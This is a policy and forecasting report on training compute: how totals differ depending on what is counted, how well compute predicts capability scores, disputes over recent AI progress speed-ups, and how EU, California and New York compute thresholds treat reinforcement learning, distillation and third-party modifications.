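Generating the text is usually the smaller cost. DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours to create the fine-tuning data for R1, about 3% of the GPU-hours it reported for reasoning training. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Anthropic does not publish Claude's size, but suppose each exchange contained 2,000 generated tokens and the model had 100 billion active parameters:

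13 million × 2,000 × 100 billion × 2 ≈ 5 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is less than 0.2% of the compute for DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. If training the larger model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it used about 10,000 times as much compute as writing the exchanges. Synthetic text for pretraining takes more compute to write because there is so much more of it. A model of the same size would use 2 × 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens, or 6% of the compute for V3's pretraining.

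A figure that counts only the developer's own compute also leaves out any training another company did on the base model. For Cursor's Composer 2.5, it would miss the 15% of total compute that Moonshot used for pretraining. It would miss nearly all the compute behind Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, because Nvidia's RL stage added only about 0.4% to what Meta had already used.

### One model, six totals

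These choices would matter a lot if, for example, a company downloaded a base model, continued its pretraining, trained it with RL, and used a larger model to write some of the training text.

| Work | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Pretraining the base model (another company) | 10 |
| Continued pretraining | 2 |
| RL | 3 |
| Writing synthetic text with the larger model | 1 |
| The company's experiments and discarded models | 24 |
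| Training the larger model | 100 |

There are at least six ways to add these up:

| What the total includes | Total (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The company's own final run | 5 |
| Only the original pretraining | 10 |
| Every training stage of the released model | 15 |
| Every stage, plus writing the synthetic text | 16 |
| All of that, plus the company's experiments | 40 |
| All of that, plus training the larger model | 140 |

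The largest total is 28 times the smallest. The usual definition of training compute gives 15, while the old shortcut of multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of pretraining tokens gives 10, which is a third too low.

The best total to use depends on the question. The company's finance department needs the compute that the company paid for. Someone comparing the model with others needs 15, because that covers all the training behind its parameters. The total of 140 is closer to what it would take to build the model without anyone else's help, though it still leaves out the experiments behind the base model and the larger model. If the larger model also wrote training text for nine other models, one could reasonably assign a tenth of its training to each of the ten, which lowers the total from 140 to 50.

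The model is equally capable whichever total someone reports, so a database that mixed the methods could list compute figures 28 times apart for two identical models.

### How closely scores follow compute

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) lets researchers compare models tested on different benchmarks. According to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, it combines 37 benchmarks on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table below pairs Epoch AI's scores with compute estimates for ten models. The GPT-4 compute estimate assumes 19 million H100-hours at 30% utilisation.

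| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | Dec 2021 | 6 × 10²³ | 104.0 |
| Chinchilla | Mar 2022 | 6 × 10²³ | 111.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (updated version) | Mar 2025 | at least 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 136.5 |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1–5 × 10²⁵ | 128.3 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 1–6 × 10²⁵ | 142.3 |
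| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 127.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 0.9–7 × 10²⁶ | 137.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |

Models with more compute tend to score higher. A straight line fitted to the ten models, using the middle of each range, rises by about 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the correlation is about 0.7. But the typical model is about 10 points away from the line, so the error in predicting a model's score from its compute is about as large as the effect of a tenfold increase in compute.

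These numbers are only a rough guide. The ten models are included because compute estimates exist for them, and two pairs are closely related. Newer models also tend to be trained with more compute and better methods, so part of the line's slope is due to the methods.

At similar compute, scores vary with how a model was trained. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, none of which had reasoning training, score within 3 points of each other. o1, which did have it, scores 14 points higher than GPT-4o, though OpenAI probably used less than 20% more compute to train it. Chinchilla scores 7 points higher than Gopher with the same compute because DeepMind trained a smaller model on more text.

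R1 scores slightly higher than GPT-4.5, which used at least 27 times as much training compute. The scores are uncertain enough that the two models may be equally capable, but even a tie would count against using training compute to predict capability.

Measurement error adds to the scatter. The ECI's uncertainty range for GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7, and the compute estimates are uncertain too.

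Models from the same family follow compute more closely. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so compute rises in proportion to the number of parameters:

| Llama 2 model | Compute relative to the smallest | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1 | 94.5 |
| 13 billion | 1.9 | 103.4 |
| 34 billion | 4.9 | 102.9 |
| 70 billion | 10 | 113.6 |

Ten times the compute adds 19 points. Noise can hide the effect of a smaller increase, as with the 34-billion-parameter model, which scores slightly lower than the 13-billion-parameter one.

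The size of the gain also varies between families. In Llama 3.1, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters adds about 10 points, and going from 70 billion to 405 billion adds fewer than 3. A forecaster who used the Llama 2 results to predict Llama 3.1 405B's score from the smaller models would have overestimated it.

### The largest runs and the best models

For two and a half years, most leading models, including o3, stayed within three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute of the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. That rate compounds to roughly 56-fold over the period.

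The two trends could diverge because the largest models were not always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for instance, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform other companies' best models.

o3 scores 21 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI. On the line through the ten models, three times the compute is worth only about 5 points, so most of the improvement must have come from better methods and longer reasoning.

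A forecaster who looked at the largest runs would have come closer to the right answer, because a 56-fold increase in compute corresponds to about 17 points on the same line. But the reasoning would have been wrong, since o3 used far less compute than that. Anything that rises steadily over time will appear to predict a steadily rising capability score, and a forecast based on that correlation can fail once the two trends diverge.

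### Did progress speed up once or twice?

Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's measure of task length sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes happened around when reasoning models appeared. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

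Training compute had grown too little in most leading models to explain the change. Reasoning training is the obvious explanation.

In November 2026, a second apparent speed-up caused more disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to Eric Thomas's *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, METR used Anthropic's own version of the capability index to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's wider overall range as about 1.3 to 3 and reports METR's conclusion that most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing AI research.

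The LessWrong user nostalgebraist proposed a simpler explanation that month in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts started two years earlier. It has four steps:

1. The 2024 speed-up was really OpenAI's. Its models began improving about twice as fast and overtook everyone else's, so OpenAI's trend became the trend for the best models overall.
2. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024.
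3. They did so in late 2025, also by a factor of about two.
4. If AI assistance had caused a second speed-up on top of the first, the best models should now be improving at four times the original rate. Instead, each company sped up once.

On this view, Anthropic's speed-up could come from moving to large-scale RL, as OpenAI did in 2024, but a year or more later. Nostalgebraist adds that nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, because coding agents were not good enough at the time.

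The ECI scores up to December 2025 allow a partial check:

| Company | Earlier period | Points a year | Later period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o (Mar 2022 – May 2024) | 4.5 | GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 (May 2024 – Dec 2025) | 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (July 2023 – June 2024) | 11.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (June 2024 – Nov 2025) | 14 |

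OpenAI's pace roughly tripled while Anthropic's hardly changed, which supports the first two steps. The exact rates depend on which models mark the start and end of each period, and the early scores are very uncertain. The scores also end too early to test what happened at Anthropic afterwards.

Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, at least eight months before the company's trend changed. This weakens the explanation that RL reached Anthropic late, but the explanation could still hold if Anthropic's RL was small at first and grew large only later that year. Anthropic has not published figures for its RL compute, which would help settle the question.

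A third possibility is that Anthropic's progress jumped with the release of Claude Mythos, its new and larger family of models, in 2026, more than it steadily accelerated. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone can be read this way, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well. In that case, AI assistance could still have contributed, but less than METR's estimate suggests.

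Thomas reports that METR rejects faster growth in training compute as the main cause, although a much larger training run could have produced such a jump. Outsiders can't easily check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing in part that the details could help other developers go faster. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

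OpenAI's perplexity scores have led to a similar dispute. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the scores have improved about seven times as fast since early 2026 as they did from 2022 to 2025. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, replied that ordinary causes could explain most of this. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, when it had plenty of room to increase compute.

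If Anthropic and OpenAI each made a one-time change, progress should settle at a new steady rate, but if AI research assistance is the main cause, progress should keep accelerating as the assistants improve. A year of data is too little to distinguish these explanations, particularly since several causes may be working together.

### What forecasters use instead

One common approach keeps compute but adjusts it for better methods. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Multiplying it by the actual training compute gives "effective compute":

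effective compute = training compute × efficiency relative to a reference model

If training compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold.

Estimating the efficiency is the hard part. DeepSeek-V3's March 2025 version used about a sixth as much compute as GPT-4 and scored 10.7 points higher on the ECI two years later. A forecaster has to convert those extra points into compute:

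| Assumed gain from ten times the compute | Compute value of 10.7 points | Total efficiency gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points (the ten models) | 12 times | 71 times | about 8 times |
| 19 points (Llama 2) | 3.7 times | 22 times | about 5 times |

The two assumptions give quite different annual rates from the same pair of models, even before allowing for errors in the scores. The comparison also counts any gain not explained by compute as a gain in efficiency. If DeepSeek trained V3 on text from stronger models, for example, some of the apparent efficiency gain comes from compute that another company used.

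A single efficiency factor is also misleading when a new method helps some tasks much more than others. Reasoning training, for example, helped maths far more than fiction writing. A forecaster therefore needs a separate effective-compute figure for each kind of task.

Another approach predicts capability without using compute, by extending the trend in a capability index. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. On the three measures that had sped up, two separate straight lines predicted best, so the data showed a change from one steady rate to a faster one.

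The weakness of this approach is that forecasters can't predict a speed-up by extending the old trend line. Suppose that just before the 2024 speed-up, a forecaster had started from Claude 3 Opus, at 126.6, and assumed a gain of about 7.5 points a year. They would have predicted a score of about 139.5 for November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, ahead of that prediction by about a year of progress at the new rate.

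A capability index also has to predict something people care about. Forecasters sometimes convert ECI scores into METR's measure of task length. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these conversions greatly overestimate what models can do in real work. He says that in OpenAI's internal data, the length of tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than these forecasts predicted. He blames the benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. His data come from OpenAI and Google, and he leaves out Anthropic because it has not published comparable figures.

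The same problem makes the agreement between the ECI and METR's measure less reassuring. Both rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, so RL could speed up progress on both without a similar change in other kinds of work. Perplexity does not depend on a particular set of tasks, but it does not capture the effects of post-training.

The most detailed approach models pretraining, RL and inference separately, and Grok 4 shows why this can help. If xAI's claims are right, RL compute grew tenfold from Grok 3 to Grok 4, but total training compute grew only about 1.8-fold. The line through the ten models predicts a gain of only 2.6 points from a 1.8-fold increase, but Grok 4 scores 8.7 points higher than Grok 3. A separate term for RL can capture the tenfold increase, and a term for inference can capture the length of the answers, which may account for part of the gain.

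The inputs are hard to find. To estimate OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI had to assume that the extra training for OpenAI's early reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. With a range that wide, a forecaster can't measure how much each tenfold increase in RL compute added to the score. Separate terms for pretraining and RL compute make it easier to state what a forecast depends on, but for now they may not make the forecast more accurate.

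### Where compute still works as a guide

Training compute predicts capability best when a single developer makes a model larger without changing its methods much. Developers rely on this when they use small training runs to predict the loss of a large one. They know their own data, training settings and FLOP counts, which removes most of the causes of variation between companies.

The size of the compute gap between two models matters too. The next table estimates how often the model with more compute would score higher, based on the average gain from compute and how far models typically fall from the trend line. It assumes that these distances follow a bell curve. For Llama 2, a line through the four models rises by 16 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the models typically fall about 4 points from it.

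| Compute gap | Two models like the ten above | Two models from a family like Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 63% | 92% |
| 10 times | 76% | over 99% |
| 100 times | 92% | beyond the range of the data |

The percentages are only illustrative because they come from so few models. But between unrelated models, a threefold gap in compute is little better than chance at predicting which is more capable. A gap that size is also within the margin of error of even the best public compute estimates.

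Regardless of how well a model scores, its training compute helps to show how many chips the run needed, for how long, and which companies could afford a similar run. A forecaster who expects a run of 10²⁷ FLOP can check whether enough chips will be available, even without knowing how capable the model will be.

Training-compute figures are most misleading when used to compare models trained with different methods or at different dates. Ranked by compute, Llama 3.1 405B would come far ahead of R1, although R1 scores almost 12 points higher. GPT-4o and o1 would look like nearly the same model. A small model trained on a larger model's answers would rank too low, since most of the compute behind those answers is counted in another model's total.

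## What happens to laws that use training-compute thresholds?

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which AI models are subject to extra safety requirements. All three laws count reinforcement learning (RL), so moving compute from pretraining to RL does not by itself put a model below the thresholds. But a small amount of RL can change a model a great deal, a company other than the original developer may do that RL, and none of the laws counts inference compute.

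### Why legislators chose compute

Regulators want to identify risky models before release, and developers know their compute early because they reserve chips before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore call for developers to estimate their total training compute before the main pretraining run begins. Compute is also a single number that developers can calculate fairly easily. The Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do but considers it the most suitable option at present.

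A large training run is also hard to hide. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100 chips need about a month to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and nearly ten months to perform 10²⁶. Outsiders can sometimes spot a cluster that big, as Epoch AI did when it used satellite images to help estimate the size of GPT-4.5's cluster.

Both advantages are weaker for RL. A developer can extend an RL stage for as long as scores keep rising, so it may not know the total compute in advance. Generating rollouts also uses chips in much the same way as serving customers, so outsiders would probably find RL training harder to recognise.

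### The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP presumption

Among general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act regulates those with "systemic risk" most strictly. A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (ai-act-law.eu). The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

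The Act leaves the details of how to count training compute to the Commission, whose general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

The guidelines do not mention rollouts by name. The most natural reading treats them as synthetic data that the developer keeps private, which gives the following count for RL:

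| Work done during RL | FLOP per parameter per token | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rollouts, including discarded ones | 2 | Yes |
| Training on rollouts | 6 | Yes |
| Checking rollouts against a reference copy | 2 | Not stated |
| Scoring rollouts with a grader as large as the model | 2 | Not stated |
| Training a grader, or the second model that PPO uses | Varies | No |

The European Commission counts the compute used to generate data that the developer later discards, because the developer needed that data to find the good data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100.

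The developer can leave out safety evaluations, experiments that improved the model only through what its researchers learned from them, and the training of a larger model whose outputs it used for distillation. In the earlier example of a model with six possible totals, from 5 to 140, the Commission's method gives 16.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

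Every developer of such a model must publish a basic transparency report when it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a broader definition that also covered smaller models if a developer had spent at least $5 million distilling them from a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York amended the law in early 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment removed the distillation clause and a requirement that training had cost more than $100 million.

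The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's definitions almost word for word, including the $500 million revenue test. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations |
| RL | Counts | Counts |
| Writing private synthetic data | Counts | Not stated |
| Training a larger model for distillation | Does not count | Not stated |
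| Company that modifies another's model | Covered if it adds more than a third of the original compute | Apparently covered only if it used over 10²⁶ operations itself |
| Capable model below the threshold | Commission can designate it | Not covered |
| Inference for users | Does not count | Does not count |

### When RL takes a model over the threshold

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 13 trillion tokens. The model then writes 3 trillion tokens during RL, and the developer trains on all of them:

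Pretraining: 6 × 100 billion × 13 trillion = 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

RL: 8 × 100 billion × 3 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The total is 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU threshold. If the developer left out the compute used to generate the rollouts, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold.

If the developer planned this much RL from the start, it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of making its estimate, even if pretraining has hardly begun. If it decides on the extra RL later, it has to notify the Commission once it knows the total will pass the threshold. Releasing the RL version under a new name doesn't restart the count, because the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of pretraining as part of the same model.

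When a model's training compute is close to the threshold, measurement error can matter more than the counting rules. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer that reports 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith could have used 1.25 × 10²⁵.

A model with ten times as much compute in each stage would exceed the 10²⁶-operation threshold in California and New York in the same way. Both laws mention RL, but neither explains which parts of it to count in as much detail as the Commission's rules do.

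### RL on another company's model

The Commission treats a company that modifies another's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold for modifying V3 is a third of that, about 1.1 × 10²⁴. A company that uses 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for RL on V3 adds 42% to the pretraining compute and becomes a provider. It has to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the data it used. The combined total of 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below 10²⁵, so the systemic-risk duties don't apply.

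Llama 3.1 405B took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the same RL run on it would add less than 4%, and the company doing the run would not become a new provider. A company that modified Llama using more than a third of its original training compute would become a provider and also take on the systemic-risk duties, because the original model is already above 10²⁵ FLOP.

The European Commission set its threshold relative to the original model's training compute because the same extra training takes more compute on a larger model. But training compute also depends on how much text the model was trained on. If two models are the same size and one was trained on ten times as much text, a company can do ten times as much reinforcement learning on that model before the company becomes a provider.

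For models without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute more narrowly, as compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". This may exclude the compute used to generate rollouts. If so, only 6 of every 8 FLOP count, and the company in the V3 example has added 32%, just under a third.

A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original compute has to use a fixed threshold instead. This is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it does not. For a model like V3, the fixed threshold is about 33 times lower than the one based on its actual compute, so modifiers have good reason to try to estimate that compute.

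The larger problem is that RL can change a model significantly with far less than a third of the model's original training compute. R1-Zero's RL run greatly improved V3's maths scores with less than 1% of V3's pretraining compute. If another company had done the run, its compute would have been below even the lower fixed threshold. The Commission could still argue that such a change is significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative. It expects few modifications to reach that figure at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

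The rule also seems to leave a gap just below 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a company adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of RL to another developer's model that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The total is now 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the company has added only 22% to the original compute, so it is not a provider under the one-third test. The original developer is not responsible for those changes either. This can happen whenever the original model took between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

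Under the California and New York laws, a company is a frontier developer only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the 10²⁶ test. Suppose one company trains an open model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 8 × 10²⁵ of RL. The total is 1.3 × 10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model, but neither company has used more than 10²⁶ itself. On the plainest reading, neither has any duties under these laws for that model. A court might disagree, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to a compute count that includes the original training run.

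Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies that only use, host or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. The law is less clear about companies that heavily retrain those models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning, according to a California Assembly analysis.

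Cursor's Composer 2.5 could count as a model with systemic risk under EU law while Cursor has no duties for it in California. Cursor reported adding 5.7 times the compute of its base model, Kimi K2.5, which is 17 times the EU's one-third threshold. If that ratio is in FLOP, the total would also pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, provided the base model used more than 1.5 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so it would reach that with about 8 trillion training tokens, roughly half of what DeepSeek-V3 trained on. Cursor's added compute alone would pass California's 10²⁶ threshold only if the base model had trained on about 92 trillion tokens, which is very unlikely.

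### Capable models below the thresholds

Reasoning models have made it easier to build a very capable model below a compute threshold. R1 used about a third of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold but scores higher on the ECI than Llama 3.1 405B, which used four times the threshold. Under the EU's compute-based presumption alone, Llama 3.1 405B faces stricter duties than R1 despite being the weaker model.

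California's threshold would have missed more. OpenAI's o3 seems to have used less than 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so if SB 53 had been in force in April 2025, OpenAI could probably have released the model without publishing the report that the law requires for a frontier model.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), by Pistillo and Villalobos, is a legal analysis of how developers could stay below a threshold. According to the summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), they could fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a trained model into a larger one, or use much more inference than usual. The Commission's guidelines, published later, count the compute used for fine-tuning and, when a developer builds a new model from existing parameters, the compute used to produce those parameters. They still don't count inference.

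Distillation, which trains a model on a larger model's answers, is another way to stay below a threshold. The EU counts the compute used to generate those answers if they are private, but not the much greater compute used to train the larger model. New York's law had a clause covering distillation, but the state repealed that clause before the law took effect.

Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that inference threatens the whole approach of using training-compute thresholds, because enough inference could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. He noted, however, that many methods stop improving a model after a certain amount of inference, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual amount might not be able to use most of it. This limit offers less protection now, since AISI found that newer models usually gain more from large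 amounts of inference.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. Pistillo and Villalobos call the thresholds imprecise and argue for using them only to select models that might be dangerous. Regulators would then examine those models more closely through capability evaluations, reporting and incident monitoring. *Beyond Training* similarly argues that thresholds are a useful initial screen during training but can't govern what happens to a model afterwards.

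How well this works depends on which kind of error the filter makes. If it selects a harmless model, a later check can correct the mistake. In the EU, a developer above 10²⁵ FLOP can present evidence, such as benchmark results, that its model is not among the most advanced. The developer has to prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safety measures don't count as evidence because the Commission is assessing the model's capabilities.

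The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This power is the EU's main protection against a model like R1, but someone has to notice that a model is dangerous, and the Commission has to designate models one at a time. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) reported that an internal Commission note gave low priority to further work on the systemic-risk criteria.

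California and New York have no such power. Their revenue test doesn't extend the laws to models below the compute threshold, because it only decides which developers above 10²⁶ operations have the heavier duties. A company with $50 billion in revenue and a very capable model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations has no duties for that model under either law.

### Other ways to draw the line

Testing capabilities directly would avoid the need for a proxy. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk already refers to capabilities, and the European Commission can add benchmarks to the legal test. But nobody can run the final evaluations until training is nearly finished, and the results depend on how much inference compute the evaluator uses, as AISI's cybersecurity tests showed. The Commission also warns that outside evaluators are still developing their methods and may at first be inconsistent.

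Legislators could instead regulate developers by size. California and New York do this in part with their revenue tests, which are simple to check and don't depend on how a company splits its compute. But revenue is a poor guide to risk. A start-up with billions from investors could train a leading model while earning very little. Both states also use the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing company gets the heavier duties late. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that this might require another law.

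Counting inference compute would address Ord's objection most directly, but *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) finds several problems with this. Researchers know less about how capability grows with inference than with training, and the relationship varies with the task and the model. Several companies can also run the same AI agent without knowing about each other, and an agent can look up results that took someone else a great deal of compute to produce. The paper proposes regulating agents by how much they do autonomously. This is closer to the actual risk, but a developer may not know before release how much freedom its customers will give an agent.

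A simple total would also measure popularity more than capability. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters that writes a million 15,000-token answers a day. In a year it uses

2 × 100 billion × 15,000 × 1 million × 365 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A single cyberattack that used 50 million tokens would take only 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth as much. A per-task limit would separate the two cases better, but someone would have to monitor each customer's use and decide where one task ends and the next begins.

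Ord suggests keeping a training-compute threshold and adding a lower one for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long inference. Regulators would cover all models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, and models with this kind of post-training above, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP. This would have covered both R1 and o3. However, regulators would need a test for this kind of post-training, and as reasoning training becomes standard, the lower threshold would increasingly determine which models are covered.

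### Revising the thresholds

The EU can change its threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as example reasons. Better algorithms can justify lowering the threshold because they let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, while more efficient hardware can justify raising it because cheaper compute brings a growing number of ordinary models above it.

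*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Raising it to 10²⁶ would reduce the number of models to review but would also exclude reasoning models like o3 unless the Commission designated them individually.

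California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 itself. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It took public comments until June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Under the law, the department must consider whether developers can know early that a definition covers them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour compute over capability tests, although outsiders have so far been unable to verify most of what developers report about their RL compute.
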